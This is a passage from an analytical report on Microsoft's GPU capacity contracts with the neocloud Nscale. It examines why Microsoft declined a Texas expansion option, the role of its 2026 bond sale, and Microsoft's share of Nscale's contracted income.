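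Nscale (2026) then announced in May that five lenders, including the Nordic banks DNB, Nordea and SEB, had committed to lend $790 million against the project. The loan agreement allows for another $790 million for a further 115 MW, but the banks have not committed to that second sum.

The Narvik campus is also late. Nscale originally meant to finish it by the end of 2026 and has since pushed the date back, according to National Technology News' *Nscale raises $790m for AI datacentre buildout in Norway*. In October, Bloomberg reported that Nscale's "flagship" site in Norway was six months behind schedule, with 6.4 MW running at a data centre planned for 30 MW, according to Dina. The Narvik campus is much larger than 30 MW, so the figure may describe its first building, or possibly an older Norwegian site.

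If it does describe Narvik, Microsoft had received very little. The Texas project needs about 2.3 kilowatts for each GB300 GPU, including supporting equipment. At that rate, 6.4 MW would run about 2,800 GPUs, or about 5% of the 52,000 in the original contract. Microsoft has stayed in the project anyway. Delays of several months are common in this industry, and Pratty cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30–50% of the data centre capacity due worldwide in 2026 could be late. A grid connection that slips into the next decade is a much longer delay.

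### Sines, Portugal

Sines is the smallest of Microsoft's contracts with Nscale and has drawn the least attention. According to Nscale, the developer Start Campus owns the data centre. Nscale only had to install its 12,600 GPUs there, so it faced fewer of the risks that delayed Loughton.

Microsoft may well have all of these chips by now. Nscale had about 25,000 GPUs running at the end of August, which is enough to include the full Sines order but does not prove that Nscale had completed it. In October Ingham still listed Portugal among the countries where the two companies were working together.

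### A general retreat or a choice among sites?

Microsoft's commitment to Nscale, measured in GPUs, has grown slightly since October 2025. Microsoft dropped about 23,000 GPUs at Loughton and added more than 30,000 at Narvik, raising the total from about 191,600 to at least 198,600. The added GPUs are also of a newer generation. Microsoft would not have added them in April if it were trying to leave Nscale.

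However, the count makes the relationship look stronger than it is, because most of the contracts counted are ones that Microsoft signed in 2025 and cannot easily leave. Staying in a take-or-pay contract is weak evidence that a customer would sign it again. Microsoft's three publicly known free choices in 2026 are better evidence of its demand. It accepted the Narvik expansion in April, dropped 1.35 GW in West Virginia over the summer, and declined to expand in Texas, also some months before November. The capacity it refused was far larger than the capacity it accepted.

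The timing fits two explanations. Microsoft may have been choosing among sites all along, since each site it turned down had an obvious power supply problem: no grid connection at Loughton, gas generators in West Virginia and an unapproved grid expansion in Texas. Or it may have decided around mid-2026 to stop expanding with Nscale, and the power problems only made refusing easier.

The first reading fits the evidence better because it explains why Microsoft left Loughton, where it had a signed agreement, yet stayed at Narvik despite the delays there. Microsoft has so far kept most of what it ordered from Nscale, but it is not known to have signed anything new with the company since April. A new contract at a site with power available would be much stronger evidence than Microsoft's assurances of partnership.

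| Place | Size | Microsoft's commitment | Legal form | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barstow, Texas | About 240 MW in the first phase | About 104,000 GPUs | Signed contract, with an option to expand | Contract continues; Microsoft declined the option |
| Loughton, Essex | 50 MW, with room for 90 MW | 23,040 GPUs | Signed agreement to lease capacity | Microsoft has left; grid power expected in the 2030s |
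| Mason County, West Virginia | 1.35 GW in the first phase | Up to the full 1.35 GW | Letter of intent | Microsoft reportedly withdrew in summer 2026; Anthropic has taken 460 MW |
| Narvik, Norway | 230 MW | About 52,000 GB300 GPUs and more than 30,000 Rubin GPUs | Signed contract, expanded in April 2026 | Continues, behind schedule |
| Sines, Portugal | Space in an existing data centre | About 12,600 GPUs | Signed multi-year contract | Continues; number of GPUs delivered unclear |

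## Why did Microsoft decline, and does its $25 billion bond sale explain it?

Microsoft has not said why it declined, and the bond sale does not explain it. The sale took place at the end of October 2026, and Reuters' source dates the decision to months earlier. Investors also offered Microsoft far more money than it asked for. The explanations that best fit the evidence are the uncertain power supply in Texas and the speed at which Microsoft is adding capacity elsewhere. Both are inferences from Microsoft's general statements about its business.

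### The bond sale

On 29 October 2026, the day after publishing its quarterly results, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in ten parts. It was the company's first US investment-grade sale in more than nine years, with planned maturities of two to 40 years (Azhar, 2026, *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says*). Investment-grade bonds are those that rating agencies consider unlikely to default. Microsoft and Johnson & Johnson are the only listed US companies with the top rating, AAA, from both Moody's and S&P (InternetUA, 2026, *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій*).

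Investors ordered $115 billion of the bonds, 4.6 times the amount on sale, according to *Storslam för Microsoft* (Söderlund, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. That demand allowed the banks running the sale to cut the interest rate. The 40-year bonds ended up paying 1.05 percentage points more than US government bonds, down from the 1.35 the banks first suggested.

*Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the five-year bonds pay 5.20%, the ten-year bonds 5.55% and the 30-year bonds 6.25%. At its previous sale, in January 2017, Microsoft raised $17 billion and paid 3.3% on its ten-year bonds (Microsoft, 2017). The increase comes entirely from higher US government rates, because Microsoft's premium over ten-year government bonds fell from 0.85 to 0.65 percentage points.

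The price of insuring Microsoft's debt also suggests that lenders are not very worried about a default. Insuring $10 million of the debt costs about $54,000 a year, compared with $116,000 for Meta and $275,000 for Oracle, according to InternetUA.

Microsoft said it would use the money for general corporate purposes, which may include working capital, capital expenditure, share buybacks, acquisitions and repaying debt, according to 金融界's *微软(MSFT.US)终于动用债券市场* (2026). This wording is standard, and Microsoft described its 2017 bond sale in much the same way, although Atkins links that money to its purchase of LinkedIn. Press reports say the new money is for AI infrastructure, which is a reasonable guess given how much Microsoft spends on it. Some may instead go towards repaying the $4 billion of 2017 bonds that fall due in February 2027.

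### Why a company with this much cash borrows

Microsoft generated $58 billion in cash from operations between July and September 2026, according to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). After paying for property and equipment, it had $18.6 billion in free cash flow. The table compares these figures with those for the previous quarter, which Microsoft (2026) gave on its 29 July results call.

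| $ billion | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 55.4 | 58.0 |
| Cash paid for property and equipment | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| Free cash flow | 19.6 | 18.6 |
| Dividends and share buybacks | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Cash left over | 9.4 | 8.4 |
| Capital expenditure, including finance leases | 41.0 | 45.2 |
| Finance leases alone | 5.6 | 7.4 |

The cash left over is small compared with what Microsoft plans to spend. It expects capital expenditure of more than $50 billion between October and December, and faster spending in the first half of 2027. If its quarterly cash payments for property and equipment rose by $8.4 billion and nothing else changed, it would have no cash left after dividends and buybacks. Borrowing lets it keep paying shareholders without drawing on its savings.

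Microsoft can also easily afford the debt. At an average rate of about 5.5%, interest on $25 billion is roughly $1.4 billion a year. Microsoft earned $45.9 billion of operating profit in the quarter, according to its *FY27 Q1* results release, so it makes that much in about three days. Long bonds suit data centre buildings, which may last for decades, because a company can pay for them over 30 years while they earn income. They don't suit chips, which age within a few years, and about three-quarters of Microsoft's latest capital expenditure went on short-lived equipment, mostly processors.

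Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told investors on 28 October that the company would seek outside funding "when we believe it is attractive to do so". When a Bank of America analyst asked what she had in mind, she replied that Microsoft already used leasing as a form of financing, and that it had access to the debt markets but had not yet used them. Microsoft sold bonds the next day. Brett Kozlowski, a portfolio manager at GW&K Investment Management, told Bloomberg that the timing felt "opportunistic", since very long bonds from an AAA borrower are rare and these paid more than 6%.

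Microsoft was not short of cash when it sold the bonds. Azhar reports that it expects positive free cash flow for the fiscal year to June 2027 as a whole, while its main competitors have all started to spend more cash than they bring in. The $25 billion would also cover less than two months of the about $170 billion Microsoft expects to spend in calendar 2026.

### Still short of capacity

Azure's revenue between July and September was $33.2 billion, 48% more than a year earlier (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Hood forecast growth of 49–50% for the following quarter and said that customer demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft also had $677 billion in signed contracts that it had yet to fulfill, and it expects to recognize about 30% of that, some $200 billion, as revenue within a year.

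Microsoft was short of capacity both when it obtained the Texas option and when it gave it up, which makes the refusal puzzling. In October 2025 Hood said "We know we're behind. We do need to spend", according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). She withdrew her earlier forecast that the shortage would ease during the fiscal year to June 2026, and said Microsoft would spend more on data centre leases.

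The extra Texas capacity would not have helped with the present shortage because it could not have come online before the second half of 2027. Microsoft had to judge how much capacity it would need then, and current demand is only a rough guide to that.

### How rented capacity appears in Microsoft's accounts

Renting from Nscale would in many cases still add to Microsoft's capital expenditure. Accounting rules treat some leases, called finance leases, much like purchases, typically because the tenant uses the asset for most of its life. Microsoft adds the full principal of each finance lease to its capital expenditure on the day the lease starts.

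In its latest results, Microsoft reported quarterly capital expenditure of $45.2 billion, below its forecast of more than $50 billion. Hood attributed the shortfall to outside suppliers who delivered capacity late. Late deliveries could have lowered the figure only if Microsoft counts at least some rented capacity as capital expenditure.

If Microsoft had counted the Texas expansion in the same way, the cost would have fallen in the fiscal year beginning in July 2027 at the earliest. At the 2025 price, a 460 MW expansion would cost about $24 billion in total. Capital expenditure would rise by less than that, because part of each payment covers interest and running costs. The increase would still be large enough for investors to notice, even at a company that spends around $50 billion a quarter.

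### Could the bond sale have caused the refusal?

If Reuters' source is right, Microsoft had decided before September not to expand the contract. It priced the bonds on 29 October and expected to complete the sale on 4 November, the day before the refusal became public. The stories appeared a week apart because of when the Financial Times learned of the decision, not because the decision and the bond sale were linked.

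Microsoft may have planned the bond sale during the summer, but a plan to raise $25 billion is a reason to take on more capacity. Declining the option also would not have saved Microsoft any rent until late 2027.

A few billion dollars a year of extra rent from 2027 would hardly have deterred Microsoft's lenders. Rating agencies generally treat lease commitments much like debt, which can give a company worried about its rating a reason to shed them before it borrows. But Moody's affirmed Microsoft's AAA rating with a stable outlook in August 2026, and the $115 billion of orders in October shows that lenders would have accepted a good deal more debt.

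Microsoft could have sold more bonds if it had wanted the extra Texas capacity and lacked the money, so the argument that it could not afford the expansion is even weaker.

### Was Microsoft trying to control its spending?

The refusal and the bond sale might still share a cause. AI spending had made investors nervous, and a company with nervous investors might both turn down marginal projects and look for cheap long-term funding.

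Investors rewarded restraint in 2026. Microsoft's shares rose 9% in July on strong Azure growth and steady capital spending, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026). In October, investors sold Alphabet and Meta shares after both companies reported burning cash. Microsoft has also been careful with other costs. Its headcount fell 2% in the year to June, and its operating expenses grew 6% in the latest quarter while revenue grew 19%. The reported summer review of its data centre portfolio, during which it left the West Virginia project, fits the same pattern.

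But Microsoft was not cutting back on computing. Its capital expenditure rose 30%, from $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $45.2 billion a year later. It spent less than it had forecast because suppliers delivered late, and it expects most of that spending to fall in 2027 instead.

There is also a technical objection. Microsoft has promised investors positive free cash flow, which it calculates by subtracting cash payments for property and equipment from cash from operations. Repayments of principal on a finance lease fall outside both numbers. A company protecting its free cash flow would therefore rather lease than buy, and turning down a lease does little for it. (Operating leases, the ordinary kind, do reduce cash from operations, and Hood mentioned in July that they had done so. Which kind the Texas contract is has not become public.)

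Microsoft may therefore have been selective about sites to control spending, but that does not explain why Texas was one of the sites it rejected.

### Was the price too high?

The public evidence suggests that prices rose after Microsoft obtained the option. Anthropic agreed in August 2026 to pay nearly twice as much per megawatt as Microsoft did in 2025. If the option fixed a price close to the 2025 one, Microsoft gave up cheap capacity that it could have resold to Azure customers at a profit.

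Microsoft's own results also support this. Hood said revenue per token, the small unit of text AI companies usually charge by, was higher than expected in the quarter. She also said memory and storage had become more expensive, which raises the cost of new hardware and makes a rent agreed in 2025 more attractive.

Price could still be the reason Microsoft declined if its option did not fix the price. The option may only have let Microsoft take the extra capacity at a price that followed the market or the cost of the chips. Nscale would have had good reason to insist on such a clause because hardware costs were rising. In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company might sell capacity to big customers "as long as the pricing is right", and would otherwise be patient. He was talking about what Microsoft charges, but its concern for margins on large deals would also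 give it reason to be careful about what it pays.

### Did Microsoft doubt that the capacity would arrive on time?

Microsoft had reasons to worry about Nscale's schedule by the summer of 2026. Nscale's projects in Essex and Norway were late, and its Texas landlord, Ionic Digital, had not promised power for an expansion.

Hood's remarks on 28 October seem at first to confirm the worry. She said that, besides the deliveries missed between July and September, some contracts for rented GPU services had slipped into the first half of 2027. Nscale sells this kind of service and was due to start supplying Microsoft in Texas in the third quarter. It may well be one of the late suppliers, though Hood named none.

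But the timing makes these delays a poor explanation. Microsoft would normally have issued its forecast of more than $50 billion on its July results call, around the time it is thought to have turned down the expansion. If it issued the forecast then, it still expected its suppliers to deliver on time that quarter, so it could hardly have declined because of the delays.

Doubts about power in 2027 and 2028 are a more convincing explanation, because anyone who asked Ionic could have learned that the grid operator had not approved the expansion. Microsoft's option probably had an early deadline, so it could not simply wait to see whether the power arrived. Nscale would have to order chips, cooling and electrical equipment long before a start in late 2027, and it could not easily borrow for them without a customer. If the deadline was in mid-2026, Microsoft had to decide before anyone knew when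 the power would come.

Microsoft would have owed nothing for late capacity, but having to plan around a supply that might arrive a year late would still have been a disadvantage.

### Would Microsoft rather build its own?

Microsoft has been expanding quickly without Nscale. It added 88 data centres in the fiscal year to June 2026 and 24 more in the following three months. Nadella said it was on track to roughly double its total capacity in two years. It added a gigawatt of capacity between April and June, and at that rate it adds as much as the refused expansion, which was somewhere between 260 and 700 MW, every three to nine weeks.

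Microsoft also needs Nscale less because it has become faster at putting its own chips to work. Nadella said that over the fiscal year, Microsoft nearly halved the time it took to start using new GPUs after they arrived in its largest regions. It then cut that time for GB300s in those regions by about another 20% between July and September.

Financing is also cheaper for Microsoft. The hypothetical 100 MW project from the first section pays about $720 million a year on its loan at 9% interest. At 5.20%, the rate on Microsoft's new five-year bonds, it would pay about $650 million. Whoever owns the equipment saves the $70 million a year.

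Owning the equipment also lets Microsoft choose its chips. Its own AI chip, Maia 200, delivers 30% better performance per dollar than the latest hardware in its fleet, according to Nadella. Microsoft can install Maia in a building it controls, but its Nscale contract is for a service running on Nvidia GPUs.

Microsoft leases many of its buildings, so the distinction isn't quite between owning and leasing. Hood said in July that the quarter's finance leases were mainly for large data centre sites. In those buildings, Microsoft typically supplies and runs the computers itself, whereas with Nscale it rents the computers as well. It may want fewer deals like Nscale's while continuing to lease buildings for its own computers.

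If Microsoft now prefers to buy more of its own chips rather than rent them, the refusal and the later bond sale would both be signs of that policy, because buying chips takes more money at the start. Microsoft has said nothing that confirms this, and it is still renting GPUs. Finance leases rose from 14% of its capital expenditure to 16% between the two quarters, and Hood still expects the late rented GPUs to arrive in 2027. Microsoft also agreed to rent more GPUs from Nscale at Narvik in April, when its own building programme was already well under way.

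### Did Microsoft have enough capacity from other suppliers?

Nscale was one of several neoclouds that Microsoft turned to in 2025. By that November, Microsoft had committed more than $60 billion to such companies, including about $37 billion to Nscale's competitors. Amsterdam-based Nebius announced a $17.4 billion contract in September for capacity in New Jersey. In early November IREN, which like Nscale has its roots in bitcoin mining, announced a $9.7 billion contract for GB300 chips at Childress, Texas. California-based Lambda announced a multibillion-dollar agreement the same day without giving a precise figure.

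The IREN contract is the closest substitute for the Nscale expansion, since it involves the same chips in the same state. But Microsoft signed its contracts with IREN, Nebius and Lambda within about two months of the Texas agreement. When it obtained the expansion option, it knew about the Nebius contract and must have been negotiating with IREN and Lambda. If these contracts had made the expansion unnecessary, Microsoft would have had little reason to want the option.

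Supply from outside companies also got worse in 2026, as the late deliveries show. Microsoft was still waiting for GPUs it had rented, so it did not obviously have too many. It may have decided that it already depended on enough suppliers of this kind, but that reason is closer to doubt about delivery than to a surplus of GPUs.

Software improvements may have reduced Microsoft's need for new computing capacity more than other neoclouds did. By July 2026, Microsoft had quadrupled the amount of work its hardware could do for Copilot, its AI assistant, since the start of the year. That amount rose by more than another 50% in the next quarter. Hood said such improvements had freed GPUs for Foundry, the service through which customers build their own AI applications. Getting several times as much work from the same chips can greatly reduce the need for new ones, and these gains came after Microsoft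 and Nscale agreed on the option. However, the gains have not yet ended the shortage, and Hood called them hard to predict.

### Did OpenAI's needs change?

OpenAI is Microsoft's largest known AI customer. On the October call, a Goldman Sachs analyst put its share of Microsoft's revenue for the quarter at 11%, which would be about $10 billion. OpenAI accounts for an even larger share of Microsoft's backlog of contracted future revenue. In July Hood said that the backlog had grown by 84% over the year to $678 billion, but by only 25% without OpenAI. These figures imply that OpenAI accounted for at least $218 billion of the total, or nearly a third.

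If OpenAI expects to need less computing capacity from Microsoft in late 2027, or to get it elsewhere, Microsoft could do without a large block of GPUs in Texas. But when OpenAI gave up its planned capacity in Norway in April 2026, Microsoft rented more from Nscale.

Nadella has given a reason to be cautious about such customers. In October 2026 he contrasted a broad base of business customers with "four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you", and said he did not consider the latter a business. He added that Microsoft would still sell to large customers at the right price. A year earlier, when Microsoft had just signed the Texas contract, he said that each time Microsoft refused some business, he felt better the next day, and that the company had to pay for its own research, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*.

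These remarks support the idea that Microsoft no longer wanted to add very large blocks of capacity for AI developers. A single site with hundreds of megawatts of identical GPUs suits a developer training a large model, but Nadella prefers what he calls a fungible fleet, which Microsoft can switch between customers and uses as demand changes.

The weak point in this explanation is that neither company has said who uses or will use the Texas capacity, which may never have been meant for OpenAI. Microsoft also signed a large new Azure commitment between July and September, with a customer Hood did not name, so it had not stopped taking such business. And Nadella held much the same view in October 2025, when Microsoft wanted the option.

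### Was Microsoft waiting for newer chips?

The 2025 contract is for GB300s, which would be ageing by the time an expansion opened in late 2027. Microsoft had received its first Vera Rubin GPUs by October 2026, and it also plans to install AMD's new Helios system. At a site where power is scarce, output per watt determines how much a tenant can sell, and Microsoft says its own Maia 300 will produce 40% more tokens per watt than leading GPU systems.

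This would be a good reason to refuse more GB300s, but the public descriptions of the option mention power but not which chips it covered. If Microsoft wanted the site and objected only to the chips, it could easily have asked for newer ones, as it did at Narvik. Nscale is already financing some for Texas. It's more plausible that Microsoft preferred to use its own Maia chips, which would be a reason to build its own capacity.

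### How the explanations compare

Doubt about the Texas power supply is the best supported of these explanations. It is specific to the expansion, Microsoft could have known about it before it decided, and it explains why Microsoft kept the first phase, which already had power. Microsoft's own building programme is the next best supported. It made an uncertain site easier to give up, though it applies equally to every site Microsoft rents. The two explanations reinforce each other, because a company adding a gigawatt a quarter has less reason to commit to a few hundred megawatts that may come late.

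Microsoft may have changed what it wants to supply to OpenAI and similar customers, but this is hard to test without knowing who was to use the Texas site. Price, newer chips and contracts with other neoclouds are also possible explanations, but a fact counts against each. Some of these facts depend on unpublished terms, so a single document could change how the explanations rank. The table lists the evidence that would be most useful.

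| Explanation | Fit with the evidence so far | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Need for money, as shown by the bond sale | Very poor | Evidence that Microsoft was cutting commitments to protect its rating by mid-2026 |
| Tighter control of spending | Fair, as a reason to be selective | A lower limit on capital expenditure or leases, set in summer 2026 |
| Price | Poor, unless the option price could rise | The option's pricing terms, or a new tenant paying less than Microsoft would have |
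| Doubt about power and delivery | Good | A deadline in mid-2026, or Microsoft renting similar capacity at a site that already has power |
| Preference for its own data centres | Good, but not specific to Texas | Fewer new GPU rental contracts while Microsoft's own capacity keeps growing |
| Enough capacity from other neoclouds | Poor | New contracts from early 2026 for delivery in late 2027 |
| Change in OpenAI's needs | Possible | The name of the intended user in Texas, or a cut in OpenAI's Azure commitment |
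| Waiting for newer chips | Poor | Option terms that tied Microsoft to GB300s |

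## How much of Nscale's contracted income depends on Microsoft?

Microsoft accounts for about 42% of Nscale's contracted income, slightly less than Anthropic. Microsoft's share of what Nscale receives over the next year or two is probably much higher, perhaps three-quarters, because Nscale has yet to build Anthropic's data centre. Microsoft's refusal in Texas did not reduce the contracted total, which almost certainly never included the option to expand.

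### What the $103.4 billion counts

In the S-1 it filed on 18 September 2026 for its planned listing, Nscale (2026) reported a total contract value of $103.4 billion as of 31 August. This is Nscale's own measure of all the payments it expects over the life of its signed contracts, including payments for sites it has not built. The "active" part, from services already running, was $2.6 billion, or 2.5%.

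Even the active contracts represent several years of income. Nscale's contracts last 5.7 years on average, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*, which cites documents seen by The Information. The $103 billion total therefore implies about $18 billion a year once everything is running. Nscale's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $140.6 million, so its annualized revenue would have to grow about 64-fold to reach that level.

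The total was only about $51 billion in early August. Anthropic's contract supplied most of the increase, according to The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026). Dina (2026) reports in *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* that Nscale gave newer figures when it amended its prospectus on 12 November.

| Date | Active contracts | Active and signed contracts | Active share |
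|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $0.5 billion | $38.0 billion | 1.3% |
| 31 August 2026 | $2.6 billion | $103.4 billion | 2.5% |
| 12 November 2026 | $6.4 billion | $105.8 billion | 6.0% |

The active part more than doubled in ten weeks, while the number of working GPUs rose from about 25,000 to about 50,000. Most coverage of the listing therefore quotes an outdated figure of 2.5%, though 94% of the total still depends on services Nscale has not started.

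### What Nscale earns and loses now

First-half revenue was up from $10.4 million a year earlier. Nscale attributes much of the increase to GPUs in Portugal and Norway that began operating during the half-year, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026). But Rijo reports that providing the services cost $189.6 million, or $1.35 for every dollar of revenue, excluding depreciation (the accounting charge for ageing equipment).

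The widely reported loss of $1.02 billion covers the six months to 30 June. Nscale's preliminary estimate for nine months is a loss of $1.69 billion on revenue of $307.5 million. Subtracting the first half leaves a third-quarter loss of about $672 million on revenue of $167 million, which is more revenue than in the previous six months. Nscale's auditor, KPMG, has not reviewed the nine-month estimates.

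Nscale's operating loss for the nine months was $837.5 million, about half of its total loss. The other $854 million came from items that companies record separately from operations, such as interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments.

Interest can explain only a small part of that. Nscale's debt was $137.4 million at the end of June and $5.5 billion at the end of September. Even if Nscale had owed the whole $5.5 billion throughout the third quarter at 12%, the interest would have been about $165 million. Similarly, in the first nine months of 2025, about $366 million of Nscale's $433 million loss arose outside operations, although the company ended that year with only $78.9 million of debt.

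A more likely cause is accounting losses on convertible notes or similar securities, which investors can exchange for shares. These securities can become a larger liability in a company's accounts as its valuation rises, and Nscale's valuation rose nearly fivefold between September 2025 and March 2026. Such losses use no cash, so the headline figure probably overstates how much cash Nscale is using.

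The operating loss is still large. Nscale's operating costs were about $1.15 billion over nine months, or $3.70 for every dollar of revenue. Some of this is normal for a neocloud that is still building.

### Microsoft's $43.8 billion

Microsoft's statements of work with Nscale, the last signed in April 2026, are worth up to $43.8 billion through December 2033 if Nscale delivers, according to EconoTimes. The table shows this amount alongside Anthropic's contract and the rest of Nscale's contracted income at the end of August.

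| Customer | Contract value | Share of total | Share without Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Up to $43.8 billion | 42% | 74% |
| Anthropic | Up to $44.6 billion | 43% | – |
| All others | About $15.0 billion | 15% | 26% |

These shares are approximate because the figures may not be defined the same way. The amounts for Microsoft and Anthropic are the most each may pay, while the total is what Nscale expects to receive. If Nscale expects less than the maximum from either customer, that customer's true share is lower and the others' is higher. 李, relaying Bloomberg, does the same calculation and gets about 85% for the two combined.

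Microsoft accounted for about 86% of Nscale's contracted income in early August, if the $51 billion total at that time already included all of Microsoft's $43.8 billion. Anthropic's contract halved that share within a month.

Microsoft's share of Nscale's income won't halve for some time, because Anthropic pays nothing for the new campus until part of it is running. Until then, the 74% in the last column is a better estimate of that share, though the true figure depends on how quickly Nscale delivers to each customer.

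Microsoft's share of past revenue is harder to determine. One unnamed customer provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025 and 52% in the first half of 2026. The 2025 customer was probably not Microsoft, because Nscale didn't plan to start installing chips for Microsoft until early 2026, at Sines, the first site due.

Microsoft could well be the customer behind the 52% figure for 2026, which comes to about $73 million. At the 2025 price of about $120,000 per GPU, spread over 5.7 years, that would pay for about 7,000 GPUs for six months. A site like Sines, where 12,600 GPUs were being installed during the half-year, could have produced that amount.

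Heavy reliance on one or two customers is common among neoclouds. Microsoft provided about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and Bloomberg estimated in March 2026 that Microsoft and Meta together provided about half of Nebius's, according to 李. If Microsoft cut back on rented capacity everywhere, Nscale would be looking for new tenants at the same time as these competitors.

### Why is Microsoft's total so much larger than in 2025?

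Bloomberg valued Microsoft's contracts with Nscale at about $23 billion in November 2025. The only large addition made public since then is the Narvik expansion, with more than 30,000 Rubin GPUs. At the 2025 price, those GPUs would add about $3.6 billion, leaving some $17 billion unexplained.

Newer chips may account for much of it. According to The Next Web, Nscale had nearly 289,000 GPUs running or under contract in August 2026, of which 194,000 were from the Vera Rubin generation. That leaves only 95,000 of other types, about half the 191,600 GB300s that Nscale had promised Microsoft in October 2025. Unless the two counts use different methods, Nscale must have replaced roughly 100,000 GB300s on order with Rubin chips. The Texas loan supports this, since it pays for some Rubin equipment.

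Longer contracts could also explain some of the difference, and the 2025 estimate may have been too low. $43.8 billion for about 221,600 GPUs (the original order plus the Narvik expansion) averages about $198,000 each. If the increase came from changed orders, Microsoft agreed by April 2026 to pay Nscale considerably more for sites it had already chosen. It is thought to have declined the Texas expansion a few months later.

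### Anthropic's $44.6 billion

Anthropic signed its contract in August 2026. Some reports round its value up to $45 billion. In October, the two companies were discussing a second deal of about that size. The November total evidently did not include the second deal, because it would have brought the total to about $150 billion.

Dina describes Anthropic as Nscale's biggest customer, which is true by contract value but probably not yet by revenue. The West Virginia campus is due to have its first 2 GW running in 2028, according to 李. That schedule is tight, because a conventional data centre takes 24 to 36 months to build, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*. One begun when Anthropic signed would open between August 2028 and August 2029. Nscale could finish sooner if it used prefabricated units, which take months, or if it had started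 work before August.

Anthropic can terminate the contract over missed milestones, and Nscale still had no committed money for construction when it filed its prospectus.

The $44.6 billion from Anthropic is therefore less certain than the $43.8 billion from Microsoft, much of which is for sites where Nscale already has a building, power or a loan. If Anthropic left and nobody replaced it, the November total would fall to about $61 billion, and Microsoft would again make up most of it.

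### Was the Texas option ever in the total?

Nscale's total contract value almost certainly did not include Microsoft's option to expand. The total adds up payments under signed contracts, and Microsoft owed nothing under an option it had not exercised. This fits with what Reuters' source said, that the refusal left the total unchanged.

Nscale's capacity figures allow a separate check on Microsoft's share. Nscale had 1.37 GW running or under contract on 31 August, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026). Anthropic accounts for 460 MW of that and Microsoft's four sites for roughly 550 MW (240 MW in Texas, 230 MW at Narvik, 50 MW at Loughton and perhaps 30 MW at Sines), which leaves about 360 MW for other customers.

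An option of 460 or 700 MW would not fit into that remainder. A 260 MW option, the smallest reported, would fit but leave only about 100 MW for other customers, whose contracts are worth $15 billion. Those customers would then be paying about $150 million per megawatt, far more than even Anthropic agreed to pay.

The refusal could still lower what investors think Nscale is worth. Investors who read the 2025 announcement might have expected Microsoft to add a second Texas phase to the contracts in the prospectus, and they now have to assume that Nscale will find another tenant.

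### Did Nscale tell investors that Microsoft had declined?

The S-1 probably did not mention the refusal. The filing had been public for seven weeks when the Financial Times reported the refusal, yet the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. An EconoTimes article cited the filing for Microsoft's signed contracts but Reuters' source for the refusal. This evidence is indirect, since reporters could have missed a sentence deep in a long prospectus.

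US securities law requires a prospectus to include facts that a reasonable investor would consider important, and forbids omissions that make its other statements misleading. Nscale could argue that it did not have to disclose the refusal because it had never counted the option as income and Microsoft had broken no contract. It could add that the landlord, Ionic Digital, did not yet have the electrical power.

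Microsoft accounts for two-fifths of Nscale's contracts, and the Financial Times estimated that the option to expand in Texas was worth tens of billions of dollars. Ionic mentioned the option in its own filing in June. Nscale's case is weakest if its prospectus presented Texas as a place where Microsoft might expand. Nscale had less to correct if the prospectus didn't include such an expansion.

Earlier drafts may settle part of this. Nscale submitted its first draft confidentially on 17 February 2026 and amended versions in May, June and August, according to Rijo. The US regulator publishes such drafts once a company files openly. If the option appeared in the February draft and was gone by August, that would suggest Nscale knew of the refusal and removed the option without explanation. It would also help to date Microsoft's decision.

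### Does the Loughton exit reduce the total?

It may have, but by no more than about 4%. Microsoft's contract there was worth about $2.8 billion at the 2025 price per GPU, or about $4.6 billion at the $198,000 average.

Loughton was part of the October 2025 agreement, which Nscale (2025) said "expands and reaffirms" its plans for a British supercomputer with Microsoft, so the $43.8 billion probably included the site. Aker's chief executive called Loughton a "minor contract", which suggests that a contract for it existed.

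Yet the total rose by $2.4 billion between the end of August and 12 November, during which Microsoft confirmed that it had left. If Nscale removed Loughton during that time, it must have signed between $5 billion and $7 billion of other business. Microsoft may instead have told Nscale privately before 31 August that it was leaving, in which case the $103.4 billion already excluded the site. Or Nscale may still be counting the site. An updated figure for Microsoft's statements of work would help show which explanation is right.

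### How a take-or-pay contract can fail to pay

Nscale says in its prospectus that its take-or-pay contracts secure its cash flows for several years. A delayed project in Norway shows how much income those contracts can leave unprotected.

Bloomberg reported that a Norwegian site was six months late, with 6.4 MW of a planned 30 MW running. The site was probably Glomfjord, near the Arctic Circle, where Computer Weekly puts Nscale's capacity at 30 MW, with 60 MW planned.

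If the customer had a take-or-pay contract for all 30 MW, it would owe nothing for the missing 23.6 MW. At the 2025 Texas price of about $9 million per megawatt a year, Nscale would have earned up to $107 million from that capacity in six months. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was only about a third more than that. Nscale would still have had to pay its staff and suppliers.

Whether a delay postpones income or reduces it depends on the contract. If the customer's term starts when the service does, a six-month delay moves every payment back by six months, but if the term ends on a fixed date, the customer pays for six fewer months. A long enough delay may also allow the customer to cancel.

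Glomfjord should have been one of Nscale's easier projects. It runs on hydroelectric power and uses prefabricated units, which Nscale can make itself because it bought their manufacturer, Kontena, in 2024. Nscale can deliver these units in months, so a six-month delay at Glomfjord is a poor sign for sites that need conventional construction.

A similar delay in Texas would cost far more. The 104,000 GPUs for Microsoft were worth about $12.5 billion at the 2025 price, or about $180 million a month over 5.7 years. Each month with none of them working would postpone more income than Nscale earned in the first half of 2026. Computer Weekly gives the third quarter of 2027 as the start of service, a year later than Nscale announced. That may be a misprint, since Nscale is already paying rent there.

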